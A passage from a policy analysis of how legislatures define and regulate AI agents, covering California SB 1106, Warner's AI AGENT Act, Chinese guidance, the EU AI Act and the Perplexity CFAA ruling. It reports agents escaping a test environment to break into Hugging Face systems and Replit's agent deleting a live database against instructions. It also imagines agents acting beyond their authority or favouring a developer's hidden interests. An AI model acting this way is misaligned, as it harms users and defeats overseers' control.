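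| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. SB 53's count of training operations is a cruder measure, but it includes reinforcement learning, which a limit on loss does not cover.

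Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so its perplexity becomes infinite as soon as the test text contains one, yet the model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might struggle to tell whether an unusual training objective was meant to get around the limit or was honest research.

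The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that capability among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. By this rough estimate, a limit might halve the pace of progress at most, and it could slow progress less because companies would put more effort into the training it did not cover.

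Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as a start, if a reasonable third party enforces it. They worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force and then use them all at once if it ended. Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions describe what a model can do, so regulators would again need the tests that Biden's order lacked in 2023.

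## Bills that define an AI agent

The state laws on frontier models apply to the companies that train the models, so they do not cover a business that builds an agent on another company's model. A legislature that wants to regulate such a business has to define "agent". Three Chinese government bodies published a definition in May 2026, and legislators in Sacramento and Washington each drafted one that June. California's attempt best illustrates the drafting problem, because the objections, alternatives and replacement text are all on record.

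### California's first wording

Senate Bill 1106 was still titled "Data brokers" when the Senate passed it 39 to 0 on 19 May 2026, according to *Data brokers* (2026), a page on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. On 11 June its sponsor, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, replaced the contents with a definition of "agentic artificial intelligence", so the Senate never voted on the definition.

The June text, reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026), covered "stochastic artificial intelligence" that had all three of these abilities, alone or together with other agentic AI:

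- working towards multistep or abstract objectives through "dynamic task decomposition or delegation"
- taking actions, such as running code externally, using outside tools, making purchases or opening accounts that need a login
- "egressing the network or shell" of the AI system or its user

Stochastic means involving chance, and a language model usually picks each token at random, favouring the more likely ones. A shell is a program that accepts typed commands on a computer, and egress means exit, so the third ability is roughly the ability to reach beyond the machine or network the system runs on. The text excluded systems that could respond only to a user's direct prompts and had neither network egress nor shell access.

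The bill would have added this term to a law on disclosing training data without changing any duty in that law. It would also have required the state's Office of Emergency Services, which analyses AI threats to critical infrastructure, to include agents in its recommendations. It would have imposed no new duties on companies. In Schuett's terms, Cabaldon's definition had almost no scope clause.

### Objections to "stochastic" and to "all"

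The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, offered to support the bill if the legislature changed the definition. It objected first to "stochastic", which describes how current language models work. Companies are developing agents that combine several methods, and an enforcement agency would have to determine how much a system relies on chance before applying the law. Developers could also avoid the definition easily, because they can usually set a model to pick the most probable token every time. The coding agent Mender would do much the same work with that setting, and its maker could argue that chance no longer played a part.

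CAIDP's second objection was that the definition required all three abilities. A system that carried out tasks and used outside services by itself would fall outside the definition if it could not also leave its network. The governments negotiating over autonomous weapons had the same problem, because each verb they added with "and" could exclude more weapons. CAIDP also thought that the references to network egress, purchases and logins were too narrow or would soon be out of date.

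The committee's staff agreed that the definition was "neither simple nor broad". They argued that businesses and courts should not have to settle technical questions about a product's design to learn whether a statute applies, and that a durable definition "focuses on what a system does, rather than how it does ...". This is the usual argument for a function-based definition. The staff added that a later statute can easily narrow a broad term, for example by defining a "covered AI system", but that widening a narrow one is harder. California's definition of AI took effect in January 2025 and was in thirteen sections of the state's codes eighteen months later, so a mistake in defining agents could spread as quickly.

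The staff's advice has a drawback that they do not discuss. A definition can be judged over-inclusive only against some aim, and an umbrella term written before anyone has chosen a duty has none. Mender would count as agentic AI on both a student's laptop and a water company's control system, and the definition gives no reason to treat the two differently. A later statute would have to supply that reason, whereas Schuett would have started with it.

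### Two alternatives and a problem with "multiple"

The staff drafted their own definition, which covered an AI system "composed of one or more agents" that can break down tasks, adapt to changing conditions and choose or carry out actions towards complex objectives, "autonomously or semi-autonomously". Including semi-autonomous systems would stop a company from avoiding the definition by adding an approval step, but it might also cover a lot of ordinary office software. The draft did not define "agents", even though the definition relied on that word.

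CAIDP's version replaced "all" with "or". Planning and carrying out tasks with little human intervention would satisfy the list, and so would using outside tools on a user's behalf. But CAIDP also required the AI to have "multiple coordinated AI agents". Like the European Data Protection Supervisor's description, this requirement would exclude Mender, whatever it could do.

A February 2026 OECD report, which the staff quote, uses almost the same phrase. The OECD compared academic definitions and found two terms in use. An "AI agent" perceives and acts on its surroundings with some autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. "Agentic AI" generally means several co-ordinated agents that divide up work and pursue complex objectives over long periods with little supervision.

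The distinction is a useful account of how researchers talk. The OECD did not offer it as law, and it would make a poor legal threshold because a single agent can already destroy a live database it has access to. Osmond and Jego find the same requirement in a European Commission report on the agent industry. They dispute it using developers' own documentation, in which one system with tools and a goal is enough.

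### The July text and the end of the bill

The committee adopted neither alternative. On 1 July it voted 12 to 0 to replace the definition with wording from Cabaldon, which GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), another bill-tracking page, prints in full. The new text covers AI systems that can handle abstract or multi-step goals by "independently breaking them into tasks or delegating them". To be covered, a system must also adjust its behaviour according to results "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent" and be able to "act in the world".

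The revised definition dropped the word "stochastic". It turned the old list of actions into examples, so any way of acting in the world would qualify, and a system no longer had to be able to leave its network. The definition still required both planning and acting.

The wording had two faults. The last example of acting in the world is "operating outside its own", with no noun after it. Cabaldon presumably meant "network" or "environment", but the word is missing in both places where the bill prints the definition. The definition also departs from the staff's principle of describing what a system does, because it requires the system to break a goal into tasks. That is a way of working, and an agent may reach the goal without it. Mender's loop picks a command, reads the result and picks another, and may never draw up a list of tasks. A court would probably treat the series of commands as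 the tasks, but a definition based only on what a system does would not have raised the question. The staff's own draft contained the same condition.

California's Department of Technology keeps an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. The committee also amended the bill to add agentic AI to this inventory, which was the definition's first practical use. Officials would then have had to decide whether to list an office assistant that can move meetings in a calendar.

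On 5 August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file, where costly bills wait for the committee to decide on them together. It held the bill there on 13 August, and the published record includes no reason. The committee reviews bills for their cost, and nobody had registered opposition, so the outcome is weak evidence about the quality of the definition. The legislature's two-year session ended that month, so any new attempt needs a new bill.

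CAIDP wrote that SB 1106 would be the first state or federal law to define agentic AI. As of early December 2026, no legislature appears to have enacted such a definition. In October, Larry Catá Backer of Penn State compared thirteen instruments on the governance of agents. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China’s Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026), two of the thirteen are laws, the EU's AI Act and a Japanese law promoting AI, both of which cover AI in general.

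### Warner's bill: an agent is whatever a user authorises

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as part of a larger package (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). The consumer protection bill would let people use software of their choice to shop, post or change settings for them on large online platforms, meaning services with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

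The June draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), uses the term "custodial user agent" for a software-based agent that is "expressly authorized by a user" to deal with a large platform on that user's behalf, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The definition does not require planning or autonomy, and it does not use the term "artificial intelligence", which the draft defines elsewhere. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the bill as covering programs that use an AI model to plan and act autonomously. The draft's definition is wider than that, although Warner surely had those programs in mind.

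Its legal effect is far greater than SB 1106's. Platforms would have to give these agents access on the same terms as users, once their providers had registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Each agent would have to act with the care of a prudent person, keep real-time records and avoid gaining at its user's expense, and no contract could waive these duties. A person who writes a script to manage a personal account counts as a provider, so they would also have to register before using the new access.

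Warner's bill therefore partly reverses the usual incentive to avoid a regulatory definition. Nvidia redesigned chips so that an export control entry would not cover them, but the maker of a shopping agent may want Warner's definition to cover its product, because a platform could otherwise shut the product out. A company that depends on advertising revenue might still prefer not to be covered, since the bill's duties forbid using customers' data for advertising. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill does not address an agent that takes over the user's own browser and appears to the platform as the user, so a company could avoid the definition by building one.

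The definition is also unclear about what "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable" describes. If these adjectives describe the user's authorisation, an agent that later misbehaves is still covered. If they describe the agent's conduct, an agent that acts secretly is not a custodial user agent and has none of the duties. The first reading makes more sense because a user can revoke an authorisation but not an action, and the definition would be clearer if it specified that reading.

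Either way, the definition does not cover agents that no user has sent. When Warner introduced the bill, he cited an attack that month on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into part of the site's systems. No customer had authorised those agents to deal with any platform. A different bill in his package, on testing advanced models, addresses this problem more directly.

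### Definitions in Chinese and Singaporean guidance

In October 2025, DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, still called Chinese regulation specific to agents "nascent". On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other bodies issued Implementation Opinions on agents. They define agents as intelligent systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Sinocism, a newsletter that prints the Chinese beside an English translation, applies "autonomous" to all five abilities. The word appears only once in the Chinese, before "perception", but it is naturally read as covering all five.

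This definition would be demanding in a statute, because it joins the five abilities with "and". An agent that forgot everything between tasks might fall outside it for lack of memory, unless the text that its scaffold feeds back during a task counts as memory. But the definition opens a policy document, and companies' duties do not follow directly from it. Under the policy, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, requirements will vary with an agent's setting. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses to permit and may require filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, they will rely mostly on companies' self-assessment and platforms' rules. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore matters less than where it is used, much as the definition of an autonomous weapon matters less under the two-tier approach.

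In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official gave the government's reasons: agents combine high autonomy with "elevated permissions", which creates risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The definition includes autonomy but not elevated permissions.

Singapore's government launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. The launch version loosely described agents as systems that plan and act over several steps towards a user's goal. The current edition, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), introduces agents through their core components. Osmond and Jego criticise Singapore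 for not defining agentic AI, but they examined its general AI framework of 2020. Because the new framework is voluntary, companies gain nothing by arguing that their products fall outside it, so a loose description does little harm.

Backer concludes that instruments like these share a vocabulary of autonomy, oversight and accountability that hides sharp differences in what they do. The definitions support this conclusion because they serve different purposes. Cabaldon wanted a term that later laws could borrow, Warner needed to identify who may enter a platform, and the Chinese bodies were describing an industry they meant to promote and supervise. A definition that suits one of these purposes can be wrong for another.

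### Four systems under four definitions

Four imaginary products illustrate the differences. The first is a chatbot that runs one web search on the user's question and then answers. The second is a version of Mender that edits files and runs tests through a shell on a computer with no network connection. The third is a script that sends a household's grocery order to a very large online shop every Friday. A programmer fixed all its steps, and only one of them calls a language model, to choose substitutes for out-of-stock goods. The household has authorised the script in writing and can withdraw permission.

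The last is a set of three agents, sold together, that book holidays through a very large travel site with the customer's written authority. Each does a job the others cannot: one divides up the work, one operates the customer's accounts, and one carries data in and out of the network.

| System | SB 1106, June | SB 1106, July | AI AGENT Act draft | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with one web search | No | No | Probably not | Probably not |
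| Coding agent with no network | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fixed script with one model call | No | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Three agents with one ability each | Unclear | Yes, if they are one system | Yes | Yes, if they are one system |

The definitions all exclude the chatbot, but narrowly. It uses an outside tool and reaches the internet, so it has two of the three abilities in the June text, and its network access means that the exclusion for systems that only answer prompts does not apply. It falls outside both Californian texts because it does not break a goal into tasks. If it planned its own series of searches, as many chatbots already do, the June text would cover it and the July text probably would too, even though it still only read web pages and wrote answers. Warner's draft does not cover it because it has no express authority to deal with a platform for anyone. The Chinese definition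 requires execution, and it is hard to say what the chatbot executes.

The June version of the Californian text excludes the isolated coding agent because it required an ability to get out of the network. The July version covers the agent because it counts running code as acting in the world, wherever the code runs. The Chinese definition probably covers it too, since the agent reads test results, keeps a record of its work, chooses commands and runs them. Warner's draft excludes it because the agent can't reach a platform.

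Whether a bill should cover an isolated agent depends on the harm in question. Such an agent can't attack a stranger's computer, but it may write faulty code that people later install, and its isolation may fail. The June text's definition depended on what a system is "capable" of, so the OpenAI agents that got out of their test environment could have met the network condition even before they escaped, when their developer would have classified them as contained.

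Only Warner's draft clearly covers the grocery script. Both Californian texts exclude it because the programmer, not the model, broke the job into steps. It is unclear whether the Chinese definition covers it, because the script perceives, remembers and executes to some extent but makes only one decision that nobody wrote out in advance. Warner's test doesn't depend on who planned the steps, which seems right for consumer protection because a script can overspend or leak an address as easily as an agent can. The number of steps a system plans is also a poor guide to how much any one step matters. The Californian texts would exclude a fixed script even if its single model call decided whether to shut down a pumping station.

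The June text is circular when applied to the three travel agents. Each lacks two of the required abilities and may make up for them only "in conjunction with other agentic artificial intelligence", so whether each one is agentic depends on whether the others are. The definition is equally consistent with all three being agentic and with none being agentic. A court could avoid this circularity by treating the whole product as a single AI, since Californian law defines AI as a kind of "system".

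The July text dropped the circular phrase but needs the same step. Taken separately, none of the three agents both plans and acts, because the planner delegates the actions to the other two. The Chinese definition also leaves open what counts as one system. The answer is fairly easy when the agents are sold as one product, but groups can also form without a seller. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, traced the Hugging Face attack to about 700 agents, out of more than 1,200 that had used an unsanctioned message board.

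Warner's draft avoids the problem by basing coverage on the user's authority. It covers the holiday product because the customer authorised it. An agent may pass that authority to another company's system only with the customer's specific permission, and the receiving agent then has the same duties. The OECD's phrase about co-ordinated agents would instead make the holiday product a typical case of agentic AI and exclude Mender.

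### What "independently" can mean

The July text depends heavily on the word "independently", and people who propose rules for agents often speak of "self-initiated" tool use. But a user normally sets an agent's goal, and a developer decides which tools it has, so it is unclear what is left for the agent to initiate.

Osmond and Jego argue that AI agents do very little independently. They cite the Bank of Singapore, which announced a tool for writing reports on clients' wealth and claimed that such systems can "independently start tasks", although the tool does nothing until a bank employee uploads documents. They also object to New Zealand's description of agents as designing their own workflow, since a model only produces text. They argue that if an agent reads personal data it does not need, it is because a developer gave it too much access.

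Osmond and Jego are right that how a process started should not decide whether an action is "self-initiated". If the term meant that no person had set the system running, it would exclude most agents and include the grocery script, which a timer starts every Friday. It makes more sense to apply the term to a single step. When Mender deletes a particular file, the customer has chosen the goal and the maker has chosen which commands may run, but nobody has chosen that deletion. Osmond and Jego accept this when they argue that the original developer cannot foresee an agent's steps because the loop generates them as it runs. The expert group on autonomous weapons similarly read "select" to mean finding an individual target within a class that people had chosen.

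On this reading, an agent acts independently when it takes a step that no person has chosen or approved. The July text supports this reading by contrasting independent action with "waiting for user instruction or consent". A product with an optional approval setting would still be covered, because the text applies to what a system *can* do. How closely a person must review a step for the approval to count is a separate question.

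The exclusion in the July text is less helpful. It exempts a system that "only responds to direct prompts and instructions from the user", and Mender's maker could argue that Mender qualifies because every run begins with a customer's bug report. That argument fails only because an excluded system must also lack network egress or shell access, and the ordinary version of Mender has both. A technical feature of the set-up therefore decides a case that the functional wording leaves open.

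American contract law has used "independently" for much longer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means "used independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic records, without review by an individual. Because the definition refers to a person using the program independently, a program still qualifies when the user chooses its goal. The definition has lasted through every change in AI since, but it covers the grocery script as well as Mender. The difference between them hardly matters for the definition's original purpose, which was to settle whether automated dealings can form a contract.

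### Instructions, permissions and hidden principals

Osmond and Jego go too far when they describe an agent's purpose as "strictly bound by the system prompt" and its tools. A prompt is an instruction, and a model may fail to follow it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts a July 2025 incident in which the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes, after he had told it not to proceed without approval. The agent still had permission to alter the database. Without that permission, other software would have blocked the command, whatever text the model produced.

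This supports the more important part of their argument, that a law on agents should deal with permissions. Permissions are not a complete answer either, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack got past a network restriction that might have stopped a weaker model in the same loop. A drafter could still replace "independently" with what it stands for, and cover systems that have permission to spend money, alter records or run code on other people's machines without a person choosing or approving the step. The function rule imagined for Mender took this form. Such a rule would cover some simple scripts, so a legislature would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

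The sixth point of China's Implementation Opinions comes close to this by calling for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions the agent may take alone. Geopolitechs lists the product features that such boundaries would affect, including placing orders, making payments, deleting files and emailing customers. The Opinions do not assign any of these to one of the three kinds of decision. They also give users the final say over an agent's autonomous actions. This is hard to reconcile with letting the agent decide alone, unless the final say means a power to stop or reverse its actions.

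Warner's draft bill makes the limits of an agent's authority depend on what each user authorises, and users are seldom precise. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The bill does not settle when an agent's purchase binds its user, or who bears the loss if the agent exceeds its authority.

Developers, as well as users, direct what an agent does. Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, calls the developers who design and market agents "shadow principals" in an article that The Regulatory Review summarises. A developer can use hidden prompts and tool settings to make a shopping agent favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. That agent would still meet Warner's definition because the user authorised it, even though the user may not know of the arrangement.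 The draft addresses this outside the definition, through a duty that forbids an agent to benefit at its user's expense.

Enforcing that duty requires knowing why an agent chose one shop over another. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, points out that developers cannot yet produce reliable records of an agent's reasons, and that an honest mistake about what a user wanted may be hard to distinguish from favouritism. An inspector can already read an agent's list of permissions, but the list would not reveal bias in how the agent uses them.

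## Laws that reach agents without defining them

A legislature can also leave "agent" undefined and rely on general rules that apply to agents along with much else. The EU's AI Act does this for products, as do negligence law and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for conduct. These rules avoid the drafting problems California had with SB 1106, but each needs some other way to decide which agents matter and who is responsible for them.

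The AI Act is largely product-safety law. Like the EU's rules on machinery, it requires a company to check its product against legal requirements before selling it, and authorities can inspect the product afterwards. The Act calls this company the provider, and whoever uses the system under their own authority the deployer. Agents strain three assumptions that this approach makes, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026): that the system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility is cleanly divided between the companies involved.

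### Article 3(1), clause by clause

Neither the Act nor the draft technical standards that support it use "agent" as a legal category. Article 3(1) of the Act defines an "AI system" instead. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, consider this deliberate, because a functional definition saves the legislature from rewriting the law whenever AI designs change. The table applies the definition's main phrases to the coding agent Mender.

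| Phrase in Article 3(1) | Mender |
|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | It is software with an interface, so it is more than a model |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | It may stop for approval before every command, or never |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | It reacts to test results and keeps notes, though its weights stay fixed |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | The customer's bug report sets a goal, and standing instructions add others |
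| "infers ... how to generate outputs" | The model works out each command from the text it receives |
| "influence physical or virtual environments" | Its commands change files and live servers |

Two of these phrases avoid problems that other drafters created. The level of autonomy can vary, so adding an approval box would not take Mender outside the definition. Adaptation is optional (a system "may" adapt), so a system with fixed weights can still qualify, whereas the New South Wales guidance describes agents as learning continuously. The inference condition excludes the most software, because a program that only follows rules written by people does not infer anything. The grocery script probably meets this condition through its single call to a language model, although both Californian texts would have excluded the script.

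The definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) of the AI Act includes agents because it includes nearly all modern AI. Nannini and colleagues claim that its phrase about influencing environments captures exactly what separates agents from models that merely produce text. This reads too much into the phrase, since a chatbot's answer can also influence a virtual environment and the article lists "content" among the outputs it covers. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* also finds, more cautiously, that the existing definitions of systems and models are sufficient to cover agents, but it calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

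This breadth does little harm, because few duties apply to every AI system. The Act bans some harmful manipulation and some exploitation of people's vulnerabilities by any AI system. Since 2 August 2026, its transparency rules have also applied to systems that talk to people or generate content. The provider of a general-purpose model has separate duties for the model inside an agent. Most of the demanding rules on systems, such as those on risk management, logging and human oversight, apply only to "high-risk" systems.

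### The high-risk gateway

Article 6 of the EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device or a machine, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. The second covers AI intended for a use listed in Annex III, which has eight areas, including education, justice and employment. The employment uses include analysing and filtering job applications. Article 6 exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory work, but never those that profile people, such as tools that score job applicants.

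According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, what it does to other systems, and whose rights it affects. Its architecture hardly matters. A recruitment agent is high-risk, and an accounting agent becomes high-risk if it judges people's creditworthiness. A coding agent ordinarily isn't high-risk, so Mender could delete a company's live database without ever having been a high-risk system. Mender would be high-risk if its maker intended it as a safety component in, say, a water supply, but not merely because a water company gave it wide permissions. The high-risk category is much better suited to unfair decisions about people than to damage by an agent with too much access.

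Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Unusually for a purpose-based definition, an inspector can establish the purpose from published documents, without having to infer what someone had in mind. But the provider writes those documents, and Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk rules simply by describing its agent as meant for something else.

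The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, would limit that tactic. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

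### An office agent that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells an office agent called Deskhand, which reads email, edits documents and operates a customer's other software. The company does not sell it for any use in Annex III. A furniture manufacturer buys it, and two people in the personnel department connect it to a folder of 300 applications for warehouse jobs. They tell it to rank the applicants and draft rejection letters for all but the top twenty. Deskhand is now doing recruitment, although nobody has changed its code.

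Who counts as the provider depends first on Deskhand's documents. If the brochure offers help with any office task and sets no limits, the draft guidelines treat recruitment as part of its intended purpose. In that case, Deskhand has been high-risk, and its maker has had a provider's duties, since the day it went on sale. The furniture manufacturer is a deployer, with lighter duties such as following the instructions and assigning someone to oversee the system. The result is the same if the terms of service forbid use in hiring but a sales video shows a manager using Deskhand to sort CVs.

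If all of Deskhand's documents clearly exclude recruitment, Deskhand is not high-risk when its maker sells it. Under Article 25(1), however, a customer becomes the provider of such a system if it modifies the intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The furniture manufacturer would become the provider when it put Deskhand to use in recruitment, in principle before Deskhand ranked any applicants. It would then need a risk-management process, technical documentation and evidence of accuracy for software whose model it has never seen.

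The original seller normally has to help the customer comply. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the 2026 amendments to the Act specify that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the seller has none of these duties if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. So the sentence that keeps Deskhand's maker out of the high-risk rules would usually also free it from having to help.

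It is uncertain whether a prompt can modify an intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose by the provider's documents, which the two employees have not changed. The Act also has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose, and one afternoon's request may be only that. A written company policy of ranking every applicant with Deskhand looks much more like a modification. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and these may settle what counts as a modification.

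If the request does not count, Deskhand has ranked 300 people and nobody had to test it for that job. If it does count, any employee can make the employer a provider by typing a sentence, perhaps without a manager finding out. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* uses a similar example, a document summariser that somebody connects to hiring records, and advises companies to review an agent's classification whenever they change its purpose, data access, tools or affected users. That advice is sensible for changes that people make, but an employee might only ask Deskhand to clear an inbox, and Deskhand might come across the applications and rank them as a step towards that goal. Article 25 is written for people who choose a new purpose, and in this case no person would have chosen it.

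A human check would not take Deskhand out of the high-risk rules either. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect classification because it does not change what the system is for. This makes the AI Act harder to avoid than the definition from the expert group on autonomous weapons, which excludes any weapon that needs approval for each attack.

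Under the guidelines, a company that sells a general-purpose agent can either meet the high-risk requirements for every listed use or write careful exclusions, which are far cheaper. If most sellers choose exclusions, the guidelines will have the perverse effect of passing responsibility to customers who know much less about the software.

### Delayed duties and awkward tests

No one in Deskhand's position has high-risk duties under the Act yet. The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to delay them until 2 December 2027. The rules for regulated products and their safety components now apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In general, systems already on the market before the cut-off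 date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Sellers of agents often replace the underlying model, so they will have to decide whether putting a new model in the same scaffold counts as a significant design change.

Agents that do qualify as high-risk will also be hard to assess. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that accuracy requires a correct answer, which exists for a system that recognises images but not for an agent that divides scarce housing aid among families. They also describe how Anthropic's model Claude ran office vending machines. It could find suppliers and manage stock, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A test before sale might easily have measured its ability to find suppliers and manage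 stock without revealing that it would make such mistakes.

Nannini and colleagues add that an agent's behaviour can drift during use, through memory and feedback, until it is unclear whether the provider's original assessment still applies. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace this drift. They advise providers to spend less effort classifying an agent's architecture and to start with a complete inventory of its external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Deskhand's maker would have learned about the applications folder from such an inventory, provided that somebody updated it after the sale.

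### California bars one defence

California's AB 316, which became law in October 2025 according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), applies only once someone sues. The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The statute defines AI but not agents. Its definition uses almost the same words as the EU's and is just as broad, but the breadth does little harm because nobody has to register, test or report anything. The maker of a spam filter, for example, loses only a defence it was unlikely to use. A California Legislature analysis of the bill found that no existing statute governed whether autonomy could be a defence, so without the new law judges would have had to decide.

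Suppose a technician asks Mender to fix a printing fault at a hospital, and Mender deletes the appointment records. The hospital sues Mender's maker for negligence. Under AB 316, the maker cannot defend itself by saying that Mender acted on its own. But the hospital still has to prove that the maker owed it a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the loss. AB 316 also expressly allows arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, so the maker can respond that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that the hospital was careless to give Mender permission to delete records.

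A defendant barred from arguing that an agent acted on its own may still be able to argue that no careful developer would have foreseen what it did. The two claims are legally distinct, but much the same evidence could support both. Osmond and Jego's point that the loop generates an agent's steps as it runs would help a developer argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Each public incident weakens that argument, though. Since the reports of Replit's agent deleting a live database in 2025, a company that sells coding agents can hardly call that kind of accident unforeseeable.

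AB 316 is therefore a modest law. It creates no new liability, and a defendant can still blame the user. But it prevents the people who built or used an agent from all avoiding responsibility by blaming the agent.

### Who enters a website when an agent shops?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress first passed in 1984, punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization, and lets victims sue. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit applied this language to a shopping agent in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls the Ninth Circuit the first federal appeals court to rule on agentic AI under the statute.

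The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon for the user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on how to navigate the site. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents off the site. It also objected that the Assistant did not identify itself, because identification would have let Amazon block it. In March 2026 a district judge called the question close but granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The appeals court lifted the injunction on 4 August.

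The two companies disagreed about who was responsible for the Assistant's shopping. Amazon argued that the Assistant's autonomous choices belonged to Perplexity, because Perplexity's servers direct it. Perplexity answered that the Assistant has no intent apart from the user's, and that its own servers never contact Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit held that the Assistant is a tool, not a person, so it cannot be the "whoever" in the statute, and that the user enters Amazon's computers with the tool's help. The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the accused. They noted that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for aiding a crime.

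The ruling is narrow. It does not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, or whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself gains entry. Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service. According to FindLaw, Amazon petitioned on 18 August for a rehearing by the full court. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

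The Ninth Circuit recounts that the 1984 version of the CFAA covered only government computers and those holding national security or financial data, and that Congress extended it to any "protected computer" in 1996. But the judges could apply the statute to a dispute over an AI agent without Congress adding anything about AI, as supporters of technology-neutral law would hope. The result still depended on technical design. Comet contacts Amazon from the user's machine. If Perplexity ran the browser in its own data centre, its computers would contact Amazon's directly, and the court's reasoning might not protect it, although the shopper would notice little difference. In 2016 the same court held a company called Power Ventures liable for causing messages to go out on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, but the judges in that case assumed without discussion that the company had accessed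 Facebook's computers.

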